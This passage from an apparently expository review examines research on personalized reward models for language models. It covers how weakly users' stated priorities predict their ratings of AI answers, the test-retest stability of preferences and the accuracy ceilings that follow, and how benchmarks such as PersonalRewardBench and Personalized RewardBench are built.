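That was the highest of the seven. The average was 0.09, with a standard error of 0.08, which is compatible with no relationship. The upper end of the 95% interval, 0.25, is tiny compared with the 52 points that typically separated the best and worst ratings in a conversation. Chen and colleagues also reassigned the slider profiles at random among participants 1,000 times, and the real matches did not produce a reliably larger average than the random ones (p = 0.17).

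However, the text measures were crude. The factuality measure counted numbers and capitalized words, which don't show whether an answer is true, so even someone who cares intensely about accuracy has no reason to rate an answer higher for having more capitalized words. The measure also barely correlated with people's judgments of how factual the answers were.

So Chen and colleagues tried a different measure, planned as a secondary check. For each of the 21 models, they averaged other participants' ratings of how well it performed on each attribute. They computed these averages from half of the participants and tested them on the other half. They also corrected for the possibility that people who value an attribute see more of it.

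With this measure, the average $\gamma$ rose to 0.93 (standard error 0.23). People who placed more importance on an attribute gave higher ratings to models that others perceived as strong on it. Shared preferences can't explain this, because $\beta$ already covers what people reward on average and $\gamma$ reflects only the differences between people.

People who found a model factual also tended to find it helpful, safe and well written (the average correlation between attributes was 0.92), so the result might reflect a general preference for good models. Two checks count against this explanation. When Chen and colleagues paired each priority with the wrong attribute, the average effect was −0.06. When they removed overall perceived quality, the remainder specific to each attribute still predicted ratings (0.29, standard error 0.08).

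The sliders therefore contain some information about the individual, but not much, since an effect of 0.93 is less than one rating point per standard deviation of relative importance. The comparison with the text measures isn't entirely fair, because averages over many raters are less noisy than a word count from a single answer.

Reward models also face a practical difficulty because they score texts without access to a model's reputation. Chen and colleagues tried to address this by combining all twelve text features into the best available predictor of each perceived attribute. The average $\gamma$ for these combinations was 0.42, between the other two averages, but the combinations predicted people's perceptions poorly, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.12.

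### Requests for shorter and longer answers

After each conversation, participants wrote a few sentences of feedback, and some commented on the length of answers without being asked. Chen and colleagues wrote rules to detect requests about length and found that 24% of participants asked at least once for longer or more detailed answers, while 7% asked at least once for shorter ones.

People who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations put a lower weight on length in their ratings, and people who had asked for longer ones put a higher weight on it. On the model's scale, someone who asked for shorter answers in one conversation out of five would have a length weight about 1.2 points lower than someone who never mentioned length. The association also held when Chen and colleagues used only requests from earlier conversations, so it doesn't come only from people explaining ratings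 they had just given. Relative priorities from the sliders added no detectable information about the length weight.

Developers could reasonably conclude that they should ask users concrete questions, such as "How long should answers be?", because these have an obvious connection to the text of a response. A user asked "How important is helpfulness?" could choose 100 without indicating whether they want a hint or a full solution.

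The evidence for this is suggestive at best. PRISM had no advance question about length, so the requests come from people who had already read and rated AI answers, whereas people set the sliders before seeing any. The advantage could be due to experience as much as to concreteness. The rules also found only about a fifth of the requests that an independent reader identified, and about a quarter of what they flagged was wrong. Comments about formatting did not clearly predict how much people rewarded lists and headings. Chen and colleagues added this whole analysis after writing their plan and describe it as exploratory. A proper test would require asking the same people abstract and concrete questions about the same qualities before they see any answers.

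### Predicting held-back ratings

A real relationship can be too weak to improve a reward model, so Chen and colleagues ran a test close to the usual one for personalized reward models. They trained a pooled model on text features, the identity of the language model and screen position. Its pairwise accuracy on held-out conversations was 65.8%. They then added different kinds of personal information, one at a time, and in a separate comparison replaced the pooled model with a more flexible one.

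| Change to the pooled model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sliders, linked to text features | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Sliders, linked to others' perceptions of each model | 0.02 | −0.11 to 0.17 |
| Similarity of the answer to the person's written wishes | 0.06 | −0.01 to 0.13 |
| Feature weights learned from the person's other conversations | −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.14 |
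| The person's past taste for particular models | 0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| Requests and comments from other conversations | 0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| Demographics and AI experience | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
| More flexible pooled model, with no personal information | 1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

Adding the most useful personal information would correct about one mistake per 1,000 pairs, compared with about eleven from using the better pooled model. The intervals aren't adjusted for the number of comparisons, so even the gain from requests and comments could be due to chance. Adding some kinds of personal information made predictions worse, presumably because the model fitted patterns in the training data that did not hold for new people.

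The sliders fail here even in the version that had shown a clear relationship with ratings. An effect of 0.93 is easy to detect across 29,347 ratings but is rarely large enough to change which of two answers the model ranks first.

Personal information was slightly more useful for predicting how high a rating would be than for predicting how responses would rank. Weights learned from a person's other conversations reduced the squared error in predicted ratings but did not improve the predicted order of responses. The lower error might help in guided decoding or reinforcement learning, but not in best-of-N sampling.

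If researchers compare a flexible personalized model with a simple pooled one, the flexibility alone might account for an improvement of a percentage point. To measure the gain from personalization, they need to give both models the same architecture and tuning.

Some tests avoid the problem of weak priorities by simulating choices that depend on stated traits by design. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4o play each of PRISM's 1,500 participants using their self-reported traits, which produced about 110,000 preference labels. A reward model that predicts these labels well has learned how GPT-4o acts out a profile, and Chen and colleagues' results give little reason to expect the real participants to choose the same way.

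### Why personal information added so little

Poor measurement clearly explains part of the weak link between stated priorities and ratings. The link appeared only when responses were measured by other people's perceptions instead of word counts. But the sliders were still not useful for prediction with the better measure, so there must be other reasons too.

People may also lack insight into what sways them. Participants' stated reasons for their choices closely matched their own ratings of the answer on the same attribute but hardly matched the measured differences between the answers, as Nisbett and Wilson would predict. But participants rated performance and reasons together, after the conversation, so they may have just been giving consistent answers on one form.

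Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, tested people's insight into their own preferences with less of a measurement problem. They showed 50 people pairs of email scenarios and asked which reply they would rather have an AI draft. The scenarios varied in four ways, including how urgent the email was and how much effort it took to write. Afterwards the participants ranked the same four factors. On average they put urgency first, but urgency had no overall relationship with their 750 choices, whereas effort had a strong one. Predictions that weighted the factors by people's own rankings were right 57.7% of the time, compared with 58.9% for equal weights and 61.3% for weights taken from the choices.

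So a concrete question doesn't guarantee an accurate answer. Lai and colleagues call the result a complete inversion of preferences, which seems too strong because people ranked urgency (2.06 on average) and effort (2.18) about equally. The study also used only 16 scenarios, and every choice was hypothetical.

Context is also part of the explanation. In PRISM, length mattered more in conversations about controversial topics and after longer prompts. For most features, weights varied at least as much between one person's conversations as between people. A single profile of a person averages over the differences between their conversations. Some of the variation may be inconsistency, since people do not always give the same answer the same rating twice.

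The last explanation is that six conversations per person, the median in PRISM, are too few to learn from. Chen and colleagues found evidence that people do differ in stable ways, above all in how they respond to length. The weight on length averaged 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a bell curve, roughly 9% of people would give longer answers lower ratings. But when Chen and colleagues estimated each person's feature weights from two random halves of their conversations, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02.

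These findings are compatible. In simulations where people differed as much as estimated, the correlation for length was only 0.04, because three conversations contain so little data. The low correlation therefore doesn't show that people lack stable tastes. But the evidence for stable tastes rests mainly on one statistical model, and a method with fewer assumptions could not rule out zero variation in the length weight.

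Longer histories look more promising in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* by Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026). They used about 115,000 votes on Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, to estimate how tastes vary. They estimated that a system picking among ten models' answers using only the prompt would beat the best single model 54% of the time, and that one that also knew the user's exact tastes would win 65% of the time. Learning those tastes from 40 of the user's choices would close 58% of the gap in value between the two systems.

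The number of comparisons can't fully explain the difference, because six PRISM conversations with four answers each contain 36 pairs, although from only 24 answers. The 40 choices, however, came from simulated users, whose tastes never changed and followed the form that the model assumed. Real people's tastes are unlikely to be so stable or to fit the model so well. Personal taste can also matter more in Arena, where answers averaged 800 tokens and many had headings, tables or long lists, whereas two 50-word answers can't differ much in format. Fradkin and colleagues calculated the win rates from their own model of users' choices and did not test the system on live users.

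When Chen and colleagues used only PRISM participants' earlier conversations to predict later ones, accuracy did not clearly rise with the number of earlier conversations, but no participant had more than six conversations. *PRISM-X* (2026) is a more direct test of whether a longer history helps, because it brought back some of the same participants.

The age of the data limits all of these findings. The models date from 2023, and about 13% of the answers Chen and colleagues analysed stop mid-sentence because they hit a length limit. Some of the apparent preference for length and coherence may therefore be a preference for finished answers. Current models' answers are rarely cut off and often run far beyond 50 words, so some users who wanted more detail in 2023 might now want less. The difficulty of inferring tastes from a few ratings seems more likely to persist than the particular weights.

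### A comparison with literary taste

*LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) collected a longer history from fewer people. Sixty readers answered 34 survey questions, including how often they read, which genres they enjoy and how much they value qualities such as rich characters or an original style. Each then compared 100 pairs of 150-word excerpts from novels, poems, amateur fiction and AI-written stories. Three people judged each pair and agreed only slightly more often than chance.

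This looks like a much better setting for personalization than PRISM, because tastes differ widely and there is plenty of data on each reader. Chung and colleagues report that a language model fine-tuned on 90 of a reader's choices predicted the other ten with 75.8% accuracy, compared with 67.7% for a model of the majority's choices. Adding survey answers to the training data did not help, and they conclude that stated preferences had limited utility.

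The 75.8% score is probably too high. Chung and colleagues trained each reader's model for ten rounds, tested it on the same ten pairs after every round, and kept the best result. With so few pairs, picking the best of ten results inflates the score a lot. A model that made new random guesses each round would average about 74% under this procedure. The real inflation must be smaller, because a model changes only gradually between rounds, but we can't tell how much smaller from the published figures. The majority model's test sets had about 200 pairs each, so its score is less inflated and the two scores aren't comparable.

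Logistic regression on each reader's own choices, a simpler method that did not involve picking the best round, was right about 62% of the time. The survey answers did rather well by comparison. A model that used them to predict each reader's regression weights reached 62.4% for readers whose other choices were in the training data and 63.4% for readers it had never seen. An off-the-shelf language model reached 61.4% when given only a reader's survey answers and demographics. It also reached 61.4% when given instead a persona that SynthesizeMe had written from 90 of the reader's choices, so inferring a profile from behaviour had no advantage here over asking the reader.

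That still doesn't show that the survey captured anything individual. Readers share some tastes, such as a liking for suspense and vivid imagery, so a model could reach 60% or more by predicting what most people like. Chung and colleagues don't report either of the tests that could separate individual tastes from shared ones, which are testing a pooled model on the same individual choices without the survey answers, or replacing each reader's answers with someone else's, as Chen and colleagues did with PRISM's sliders.

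## How stable one person's ratings are

A personalized reward model needs preferences that last. If Dorota clicks on the full solution today but would click on the hint next Tuesday for no particular reason, her click is weak evidence of her preferences. Some of the weak predictions in PRISM could come from ratings like this. The direct way to measure stability is to show people the same question and two answers again after a delay, and count how often they make the same choice. Researchers rarely measure this share, called test-retest agreement, for AI answers.

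### Ratings without a preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check whether ratings express preferences at all before they combine or personalize them. The argument starts from political surveys. In 1964 Philip Converse found that, on several issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly correlated. Many seemed to have no opinion and to answer anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings of AI answers into four types:

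- A non-attitude is a rating from someone who has no preference. It contains no information about the person's values, so developers should exclude it or give it less weight.
- A constructed preference is one that the person forms on the spot, as Slovic described. It is weak evidence, because other considerations may come to mind next time.
- A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the procedure, such as a rater misunderstanding the task.
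- A genuine preference reflects the person's values or tastes, even if these are not fully settled.

Repeating a question helps identify the first two types, though it doesn't always distinguish them. Consistency also doesn't prove that a rating measures what the researcher intended. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass a repeat test, even if the researcher meant "emotionally supportive".

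### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were. Neither dataset was designed to have people rate the same prompt twice, so they searched for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

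Rating different answers to similar prompts is not a true repeat. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical answers. In the other 71, people may simply have liked one answer more.

The paper also reports that the typical PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs. This figure seems to come from a much larger pool in the appendix, where 55% of 43,933 pairs were inconsistent. PRISM's 8,011 conversations, each with up to six pairs of answers to the opening message, could produce about 48,000 pairs with the same prompt and different answers. If the pool consists mostly of these, the 55% mainly reflects people preferring some answers to others, rather than unstable ratings.

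The best evidence from PRISM is a set of 44 pairs of ratings with identical prompts, answers and models. One participant scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and 54. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. They based this partly on content, reasoning that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so it is unsurprising that they classified all 18 cases with generic content as non-attitudes. They also selected only pairs whose scores differed by at least 15 points, so, as they acknowledge, they cannot estimate how common non-attitudes are.

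In some of the 44 cases, the participant may have given both ratings on the same occasion. After the first turn of a conversation, PRISM participants compared two answers from the same model, which could be identical. In one case, a participant thanked the model for its advice and gave the same reply about investing scores of 100 and 50. That exchange is unlikely to have occurred word for word in two conversations, so the participant may have seen the same text twice on one screen and raised one slider to continue.

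In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues judged three pairs of requests to be equivalent apart from their wording. People's scores for the two versions differed by at most 15 points in 71% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. These results are good evidence that wording affects ratings, but they don't show whether people would rate the same wording differently a week later. The researchers did not consider the other four pairs equivalent. One pair consisted of a request about ways of gaining the trust of children under 12 online and another about ways of gaining the trust of teenagers. The 36% inconsistency figure includes people who rated the worse request 20 points higher, although that may be the right response.

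### The effect of filtering raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. They measured each person's inconsistency on a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, by dividing the variance of the person's ratings within that theme by the variance expected from random sets of the same person's ratings.

This measure doesn't require repeat ratings. A person who gives five privacy requests 60 points each has a ratio of zero, while someone who gives them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 has a much higher ratio, even if the requests really range from harmless to dangerous. The filter may therefore remove careful raters as well as careless ones.

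Raters with below-median ratios gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the other raters did, so it makes sense that filtering changes some labels. To count these changes, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters and took their majority verdict. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the labels of 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. Some prompts near the threshold would probably change label with any half of the raters. The changes don't show that the new labels are better, and the paper leaves open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

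### Asking the same people again

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair drew on stored facts about the participant, and the other did not. Three days later, ten of the participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First judgment | Preferred the same answer again | Test-retest agreement |
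|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All preferences | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

After three days, people kept about three quarters of their strong preferences, and they repeated their slight preferences not much more often than if they had chosen at random. These numbers are very uncertain. Even if the judgments were independent, the 95% interval for strong preferences would run from about 61% to 87%, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. A language model had also picked the pairs in which the stored facts made a large difference, so people might agree with themselves less often on ordinary pairs.

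The researchers trained their reward model only on the 291 strong preferences. A language model suggested criteria that might explain people's choices, and a regression weighted them. The reward model predicted 72.8% of the choices of people outside the training data, compared with 58.1% for an LLM judge and 55.0% for always picking the answer without stored facts. The number of headings and the length of the answer received the largest weights, followed by the relevance of the stored facts. Answers that made unwarranted assumptions about the user did worse. Without the criteria about stored facts, accuracy fell to 67.0%.

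The model's weights are the same for everyone. It uses each user's stored facts, but it can't learn that Dorota likes headings more than other people do. Its accuracy is therefore evidence of shared tastes in how an AI should use personal information, but little evidence of whether individuals have stable tastes of their own.

### The accuracy ceiling

A reward model's accuracy can often exceed the rate at which two clicks on the same comparison agree. Two clicks can disagree because either one was a slip, but a perfect model is wrong only when the click it is predicting was a slip. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* nonetheless describes its 72.8% accuracy as approaching the 73.9% test-retest agreement, as if there were little left to learn, and *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) treats the 71.4% agreement between its experts as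 a practical upper bound.

Suppose a person has a fixed preference for every pair of answers, and each click follows it with probability $q$. Two clicks agree if both follow the preference or both go against it, so the test-retest agreement is

$$a = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

Solving for $q$ gives

$$q = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

A perfect model of the person's preferences would correctly predict a share $q$ of their clicks. If $a$ is 75%, $q$ is about 85%, so no model can be expected to exceed about 85% accuracy. The ceiling would be about 85% for the strong preferences in the table above and 71% for the slight ones. *TripScore* (2025), a benchmark for travel planning, uses a three-option version of this formula. From 72% agreement between annotators, it estimates that a typical annotator is right about 84% of the time.

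Noise also shrinks the measured differences between models. If one model identifies the true preference 10 percentage points more often than another, its measured accuracy is only $10 \times (2q - 1)$ points higher, or about 7 when test-retest agreement is 75%. Tests on noisy ratings therefore understate the gains from personalization. The largest gain from personal information that Chen and colleagues found in PRISM was 0.13 points, though, and correcting for noise at 75% agreement would raise it to only 0.18.

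The ceiling depends on several assumptions:

- All pairs are equally difficult. In practice people probably slip more often when two answers are close, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) assumes when it simulates ratings. If half the pairs were perfectly stable and the other half were coin flips, agreement would still be 75%, but the ceiling would be 75% too. With a mixture of easy and hard pairs, the ceiling can lie anywhere between 75% and 85%.
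- Slips are independent. If people remember their first choice and repeat it, agreement will be too high and so will the estimated ceiling.
- Preferences don't change between the two occasions. If they do, a model with up-to-date information could beat the ceiling.
- The model can't predict the slips. If people tend to click on whichever answer they read last, a model that knows the order could beat the ceiling.
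- People choose between two options, and a single click is the ground truth. If researchers asked three times and used the majority choice, the ceiling would rise from 85% to about 94%.

The first assumption probably fails for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Its model was correct on 88.8% of the pairs in its most confident quarter, which suggests that some preferences were much more stable than others. The true ceiling for strong preferences is therefore probably between 74% and 85%, before allowing for the small sample.

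### Judgments that drift

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, collected many more repeat answers to a moral question, which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The 404 people in the analysis completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six scenarios appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and their eight features so that people wouldn't recognize the repeats.

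On average, people departed from their own usual choice between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the scenario. By the formula above, someone who departs from a fixed preference 20% of the time will agree with themselves on only 68% of repeats, the same as the overall figure for AI answers. People were less stable when the features conflicted.

To look for drift, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session. The more time had passed between two sessions, the less their models agreed, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). Sixty choices give only a rough estimate of how someone weighs eight features, so two models would differ somewhat even if the person hadn't changed, but this estimation error wouldn't make the differences grow with time.

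Neural networks each trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose choices and fitted models were both unstable than for people who were stable on both counts. In every group, these networks still did better than a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on everyone's choices. This suggests people had personal preferences to learn, though the difference in architecture may explain some of the gap.

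The people with the most stable choices came to rely more on the feature that mattered most to them. They might have worked out what they valued, or they might have got tired and taken a shortcut. A developer should follow the change in the first case and probably ignore it in the second, but can't tell the two apart from the choices alone.

Keswani and colleagues also asked participants who finished all five sessions how much each feature had influenced them. The more stable participants gave importance scores that were, if anything, further from the weights inferred from their choices (p = 0.05), apparently because they used few features but reported using more. When participants ranked the features instead, their rankings matched the inferred weights about equally well in all groups. So even a person whose choices are easy to predict may describe their priorities poorly.

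A changed rating is sometimes better than the original. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people rated their own conversations with language models at the time and again later. When they changed their ratings of trust, accuracy or clarity, they mostly lowered them. Some had since run the code or cooked the recipe the model gave them. A test-retest study would count these revisions as inconsistency, although the later rating is better evidence of whether the answer benefited the person.

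### Stable tastes and shared tastes

Stable ratings alone don't make personalization worthwhile, because everyone may have the same preference. In the earlier example, 70% of people prefer short answers. If everyone's clicks follow their preference 85% of the time, each person agrees with themselves on about 75% of repeats, but two random people agree only 54% of the time. A pooled model that always predicts "short" gets 64% of clicks right, and a perfect personalized model gets 85%. If everyone preferred short answers, both models would get 85%. To know how much personalization could add, researchers need to compare people's agreement with themselves to their agreement with each other.

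*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) makes this comparison for a different subjective task, labelling techniques of social influence in text. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, annotators agreed with their own earlier labels at 0.44 and with each other at about 0.32. They seem to have had their own standards, as Chen and colleagues found for length in PRISM, but applied them unreliably. Some of the changes in their labels may also reflect learning, since they gained experience between the two rounds.

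Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, had new people rate two PRISM answers for each of 100 prompts. About nine people rated each answer after reading it, and about nine others rated it after hearing a synthetic voice read it aloud. By average rating, readers and listeners preferred the same answer for only 53 of the 100 prompts, which is consistent with chance. Single ratings were unreliable in both formats, with an intraclass correlation (1 would mean that all raters agreed) of 0.24 for text and 0.31 for audio.

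Different people read and listened to the answers, so the experiment can't show whether any one person's preferences would change with the format. Even two groups of readers would disagree about some close calls. But the effect of the format varied between prompts by more than chance would explain, and length raised listeners' ratings less than readers'. If individuals respond in the same way, a reward model fitted to Dorota's ratings of answers she reads could poorly predict which answers she prefers when listening. The new readers' scores were on average within half a point of the original PRISM participants' scores, but similar averages don't show that the two groups preferred the same answers.

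Collecting true repeats would add few ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of the items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and giving each person at least 15 to 20 repeats. If someone gives the same answer on 75% of repeats, 20 repeats measure that rate with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. That is precise enough to spot someone who clicks at random, but not to set an accuracy ceiling for each user. Averaging the repeats over hundreds of people would give a good estimate of test-retest agreement for a whole dataset.

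## Two benchmarks, one built on past choices and one on written criteria

Researchers compare personalized reward models on shared tests called benchmarks, which rarely include repeat ratings. Two of them have confusingly similar names. PersonalRewardBench, which Ryan and colleagues released with SynthesizeMe in 2025, counts a prediction as correct if it matches the user's choice between two answers. *Personalized RewardBench*, which Qiyao Ma and colleagues released in April 2026, contains no user choices. It counts a prediction as correct if it favours the answer that meets criteria that a language model extracted from something the user wrote.

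### How PersonalRewardBench selects its pairs

Ryan and colleagues started with pairs from PRISM and Chatbot Arena (now Arena). They formed every possible pair from each set of PRISM ratings and dropped pairs whose scores differed by less than 10 points. Three filters then removed most of the data.

| Pairs left (users) | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 33,000 (13,383) | 68,371 (1,396) |
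| After keeping users with at least five pairs | 10,092 (1,004) | 52,580 (1,294) |
| After removing questions unsuited to personalization | 3,927 (353) | 26,663 (734) |
| After removing pairs on which all LLM judges agreed | 1,338 (131) | 16,705 (723) |

The second filter used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge whether reasonable people could disagree about which answer was better. This removed requests such as sorting a list of numbers. The model matched the researchers' hand labels on 83% of test examples, so some pairs with an objectively better answer probably remain.

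For the third filter, five language models compared the answers in each pair, in both orders. Ryan and colleagues removed the pairs on which all five agreed. They wanted to exclude pairs where one answer was obviously better and pairs where the user had picked a nonsensical answer by mistake or to cause trouble.

This filter may make the remaining labels less reliable. It keeps pairs that language models find hard, and some of those are hard because the two answers are about equally good. People's choices are probably least stable on such pairs. Suppose clicks match the user's preference 95% of the time on 60 clear pairs and 70% of the time on 40 close pairs. A model that always predicted the user's preference would get 85% of the clicks right. If the filter removed 50 of the clear pairs, the same model would get only 75% of the remaining clicks right. Nobody asked the users to choose again,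 so the highest accuracy a model could reach on the actual benchmark is unknown.

Disagreement among language models also doesn't imply disagreement among people. Each pair has a label from only one person, and it may have passed the filter because the judges favoured whichever answer came first. The filter may also remove the pairs that would reveal a user's unusual tastes, because it can't distinguish a mistake from a real preference for an answer that all five judges reject. By contrast, Su, Liu and colleagues, in *CoPA*, looked for cases where an individual's choice went against the consensus, and used them to derive the six factors on which their benchmark scores personalization.

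The filter also puts LLM judges at a disadvantage. Two of the five filtering models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, are later tested as judges, on a set that excludes the pairs that were easy for all five. Results in *P-GenRM* suggest how much harder the filters make the task. OpenAI's o3, given no information about the user, predicted 62.4% of choices in a sample of PRISM but only 56.3% in the filtered version, although differences in the prompts may explain part of the gap.

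### How SynthesizeMe infers a persona

Ryan and colleagues put each user's conversations in order of time. SynthesizeMe learns from the first half and checks its guesses on the next 20%, and the last 30% are for the final test. The method has three steps:

1. A language model reads a question and two answers, without knowing anything about the user, and guesses which answer the user preferred and why. If the guess is right, the method keeps the explanation. In Dorota's case, "this user wants to see the full working" would survive, because she clicked on the solution. The method does this ten times with random subsets of the user's pairs and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts the choices set aside for checking.
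2. The model condenses these explanations into a persona. Ryan and colleagues had already optimized the instructions for this step by trying different wordings on other PRISM users.
3. The model repeats the guessing with the persona in its prompt, again ten times, and keeps the past choices that are most useful as examples.

The check is weaker than it sounds because it uses so few pairs. The median Arena user has seven pairs, which leaves one or two for checking. If the ten sets of explanations were independent random guesses, the chance that at least one of them predicted two pairs correctly would be $1 - (3/4)^{10}$, or about 94%. The median PRISM user has 22 pairs. If four of them are used for checking, the chance that at least one of ten random sets predicts all four is still about 48%.

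Ryan and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to check whether each persona was a strong match for what a PRISM participant had written about the AI they wanted. With the largest model, 56.1% of personas matched the right person's statement, and 46% to 47% matched a random person's. People's choices therefore contain some information about their stated preferences. But the high rate for random pairings suggests that many matches come from qualities that nearly everyone asks for, like the widely shared ideals in Eastwick and colleagues' study of partner preferences.

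### Scores on PersonalRewardBench

These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model that Ryan and colleagues tested, with 95% intervals.

| Method | Accuracy on Chatbot Arena | Accuracy on PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, no information about the user | 56.7% ± 4.1 | 54.4% ± 1.2 |
| LLM judge with persona | 53.7% ± 4.1 | 53.8% ± 1.3 |
| LLM judge with persona and examples | 62.0% ± 4.0 | 57.0% ± 1.3 |
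| Fine-tuned pooled model | 71.5% ± 5.1 | 63.5% ± 1.7 |
| The same model with personas | 72.2% ± 5.3 | 64.0% ± 1.7 |

For this judge, the improvement came from the examples. The persona alone didn't help, and examples without a persona did just as well on Arena and slightly better on PRISM (57.8%). Personas were more useful to a smaller judge, Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy on Arena rose from 53.7% to 57.4%.

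The pooled model, trained on thousands of pairs from the same two sources, did much better than any of these judges. Adding personas raised its Arena accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. The published percentages fit a test set of 284 pairs, so this gain amounts to 205 correct predictions instead of 203. Personas improved the fine-tuned model in only three of six combinations of model size and dataset. Ryan and colleagues say these gains are within the margin of error and recommend SynthesizeMe mainly for LLM judges.

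They also found that the judge's accuracy on Arena rose by almost 0.8 points for each additional pair it saw from a user's history, from 2 pairs up to 15. But each estimate includes only users with at least that many pairs, so part of the rise could come from frequent users being easier to predict. Accuracy on PRISM did not rise in the same way. Ryan and colleagues suspect this is because additional PRISM pairs often come from the same conversation and add little new information.

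Newer models score higher. The *P-GenRM* model writes a new persona and a new set of weighted criteria for each question, then uses them to score both answers. Its best version averages the scores from 16 attempts for the user and eight based on similar users. Built on Llama 3.1 8B, this version reached 75.9% on Arena and 68.1% on PRISM, compared with 67.2% and 63.3% for a pooled model of the same size. Its standard errors over five runs were 1.7 and 0.7 points. If the Arena test set has 284 pairs, however, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about ±5 points.

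The lead on PRISM is harder to attribute to chance, but not all of it comes from personalization. The pooled model gave each answer one score, while the personalized model combined 24 reasoned judgments. With only one judgment, the personalized model led by about 2 points. Its accuracy fell to 57.7% when it relied only on the histories of eight similar users, so it does use the person's own choices. That drop probably overstates the value of those choices, because a model that has learned to rely on a person's history will do badly when given someone else's.

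### Criteria from the user's own question

Ma and colleagues took their questions and criteria from *LaMP-QA* (Salemi and Zamani, 2025), a benchmark built from posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. Each post has a title that states the question briefly and a longer text in which the asker explains the situation. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, removed factual questions and posts with too little explanation. It then extracted the points that each asker wanted an answer to cover, about five per question in the test set.

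The tested system receives the title and the asker's earlier posts, but not the explanation. An LLM judge, Qwen2.5 32B, rates the system's answer 0, 1 or 2 on each criterion. The answer's score is the total divided by the maximum possible.

The criteria seem to reflect the posts well. Annotators compared them with the explanations for 100 questions and gave them an average of 4.9 out of 5. But the askers never saw the criteria or the answers. Salemi and Zamani accept that the asker would be the most reliable evaluator, but say that getting the same person's feedback for every new study is impractical and often impossible. They also point out that people may not mention everything they need, so their scoring doesn't penalize an answer for covering additional points.

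The criteria are stated preferences about one question, so they are more concrete than PRISM's sliders but may have little to do with lasting tastes. A person using a chatbot could type the explanation, but the benchmark hides it, so a system has to infer the details of a single request from a title and some older posts.

The older posts help somewhat. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.472 without them, 0.483 with the asker's own posts and 0.374 with a random person's. Salemi and Zamani also trained a model, called a planner, on other questions to predict the criteria from the title and the posts. Adding it raised GPT-4o-mini's score to 0.545. In a test with another model, the planner worked better when given more of the asker's posts.

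### One answer that meets the criteria and one that avoids them

Ma and colleagues used 2,830 questions from LaMP-QA's test set, each from a different user. For every question, Gemini 3 Flash, a more recent Google model, wrote two answers of up to 100 words. Both prompts included the question and the user's ten most relevant earlier posts. The prompt for the "chosen" answer presented the criteria as points the user expected. The prompt for the "rejected" answer presented the same criteria as points the user did not expect, with an instruction to avoid them.

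In one pair, a doctoral student asks whether to tell their supervisor that they are bored with the PhD. The criteria are:

- how the supervisor's guidance affects the student's motivation
- a comparison of the proposed methodologies
- communication with the supervisor
- a middle ground or alternative approach
- the effect on productivity and data collection

The chosen answer recommends that the student talk openly with the supervisor and propose moving towards a newer discipline that interests them more, which it says could restore their interest and productivity. The rejected answer also suggests moving towards that discipline, or towards computing, but doesn't say whether to tell the supervisor.

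A judge might give the chosen answer 2 points for communication and 1 for each of the other criteria, for a score of 6 out of 10, or 0.6. The rejected answer might get 1 point for methodologies and 1 for an alternative approach, for a score of 0.2. A judge could tell which answer is better without knowing anything about this student, because only the chosen one answers the question.

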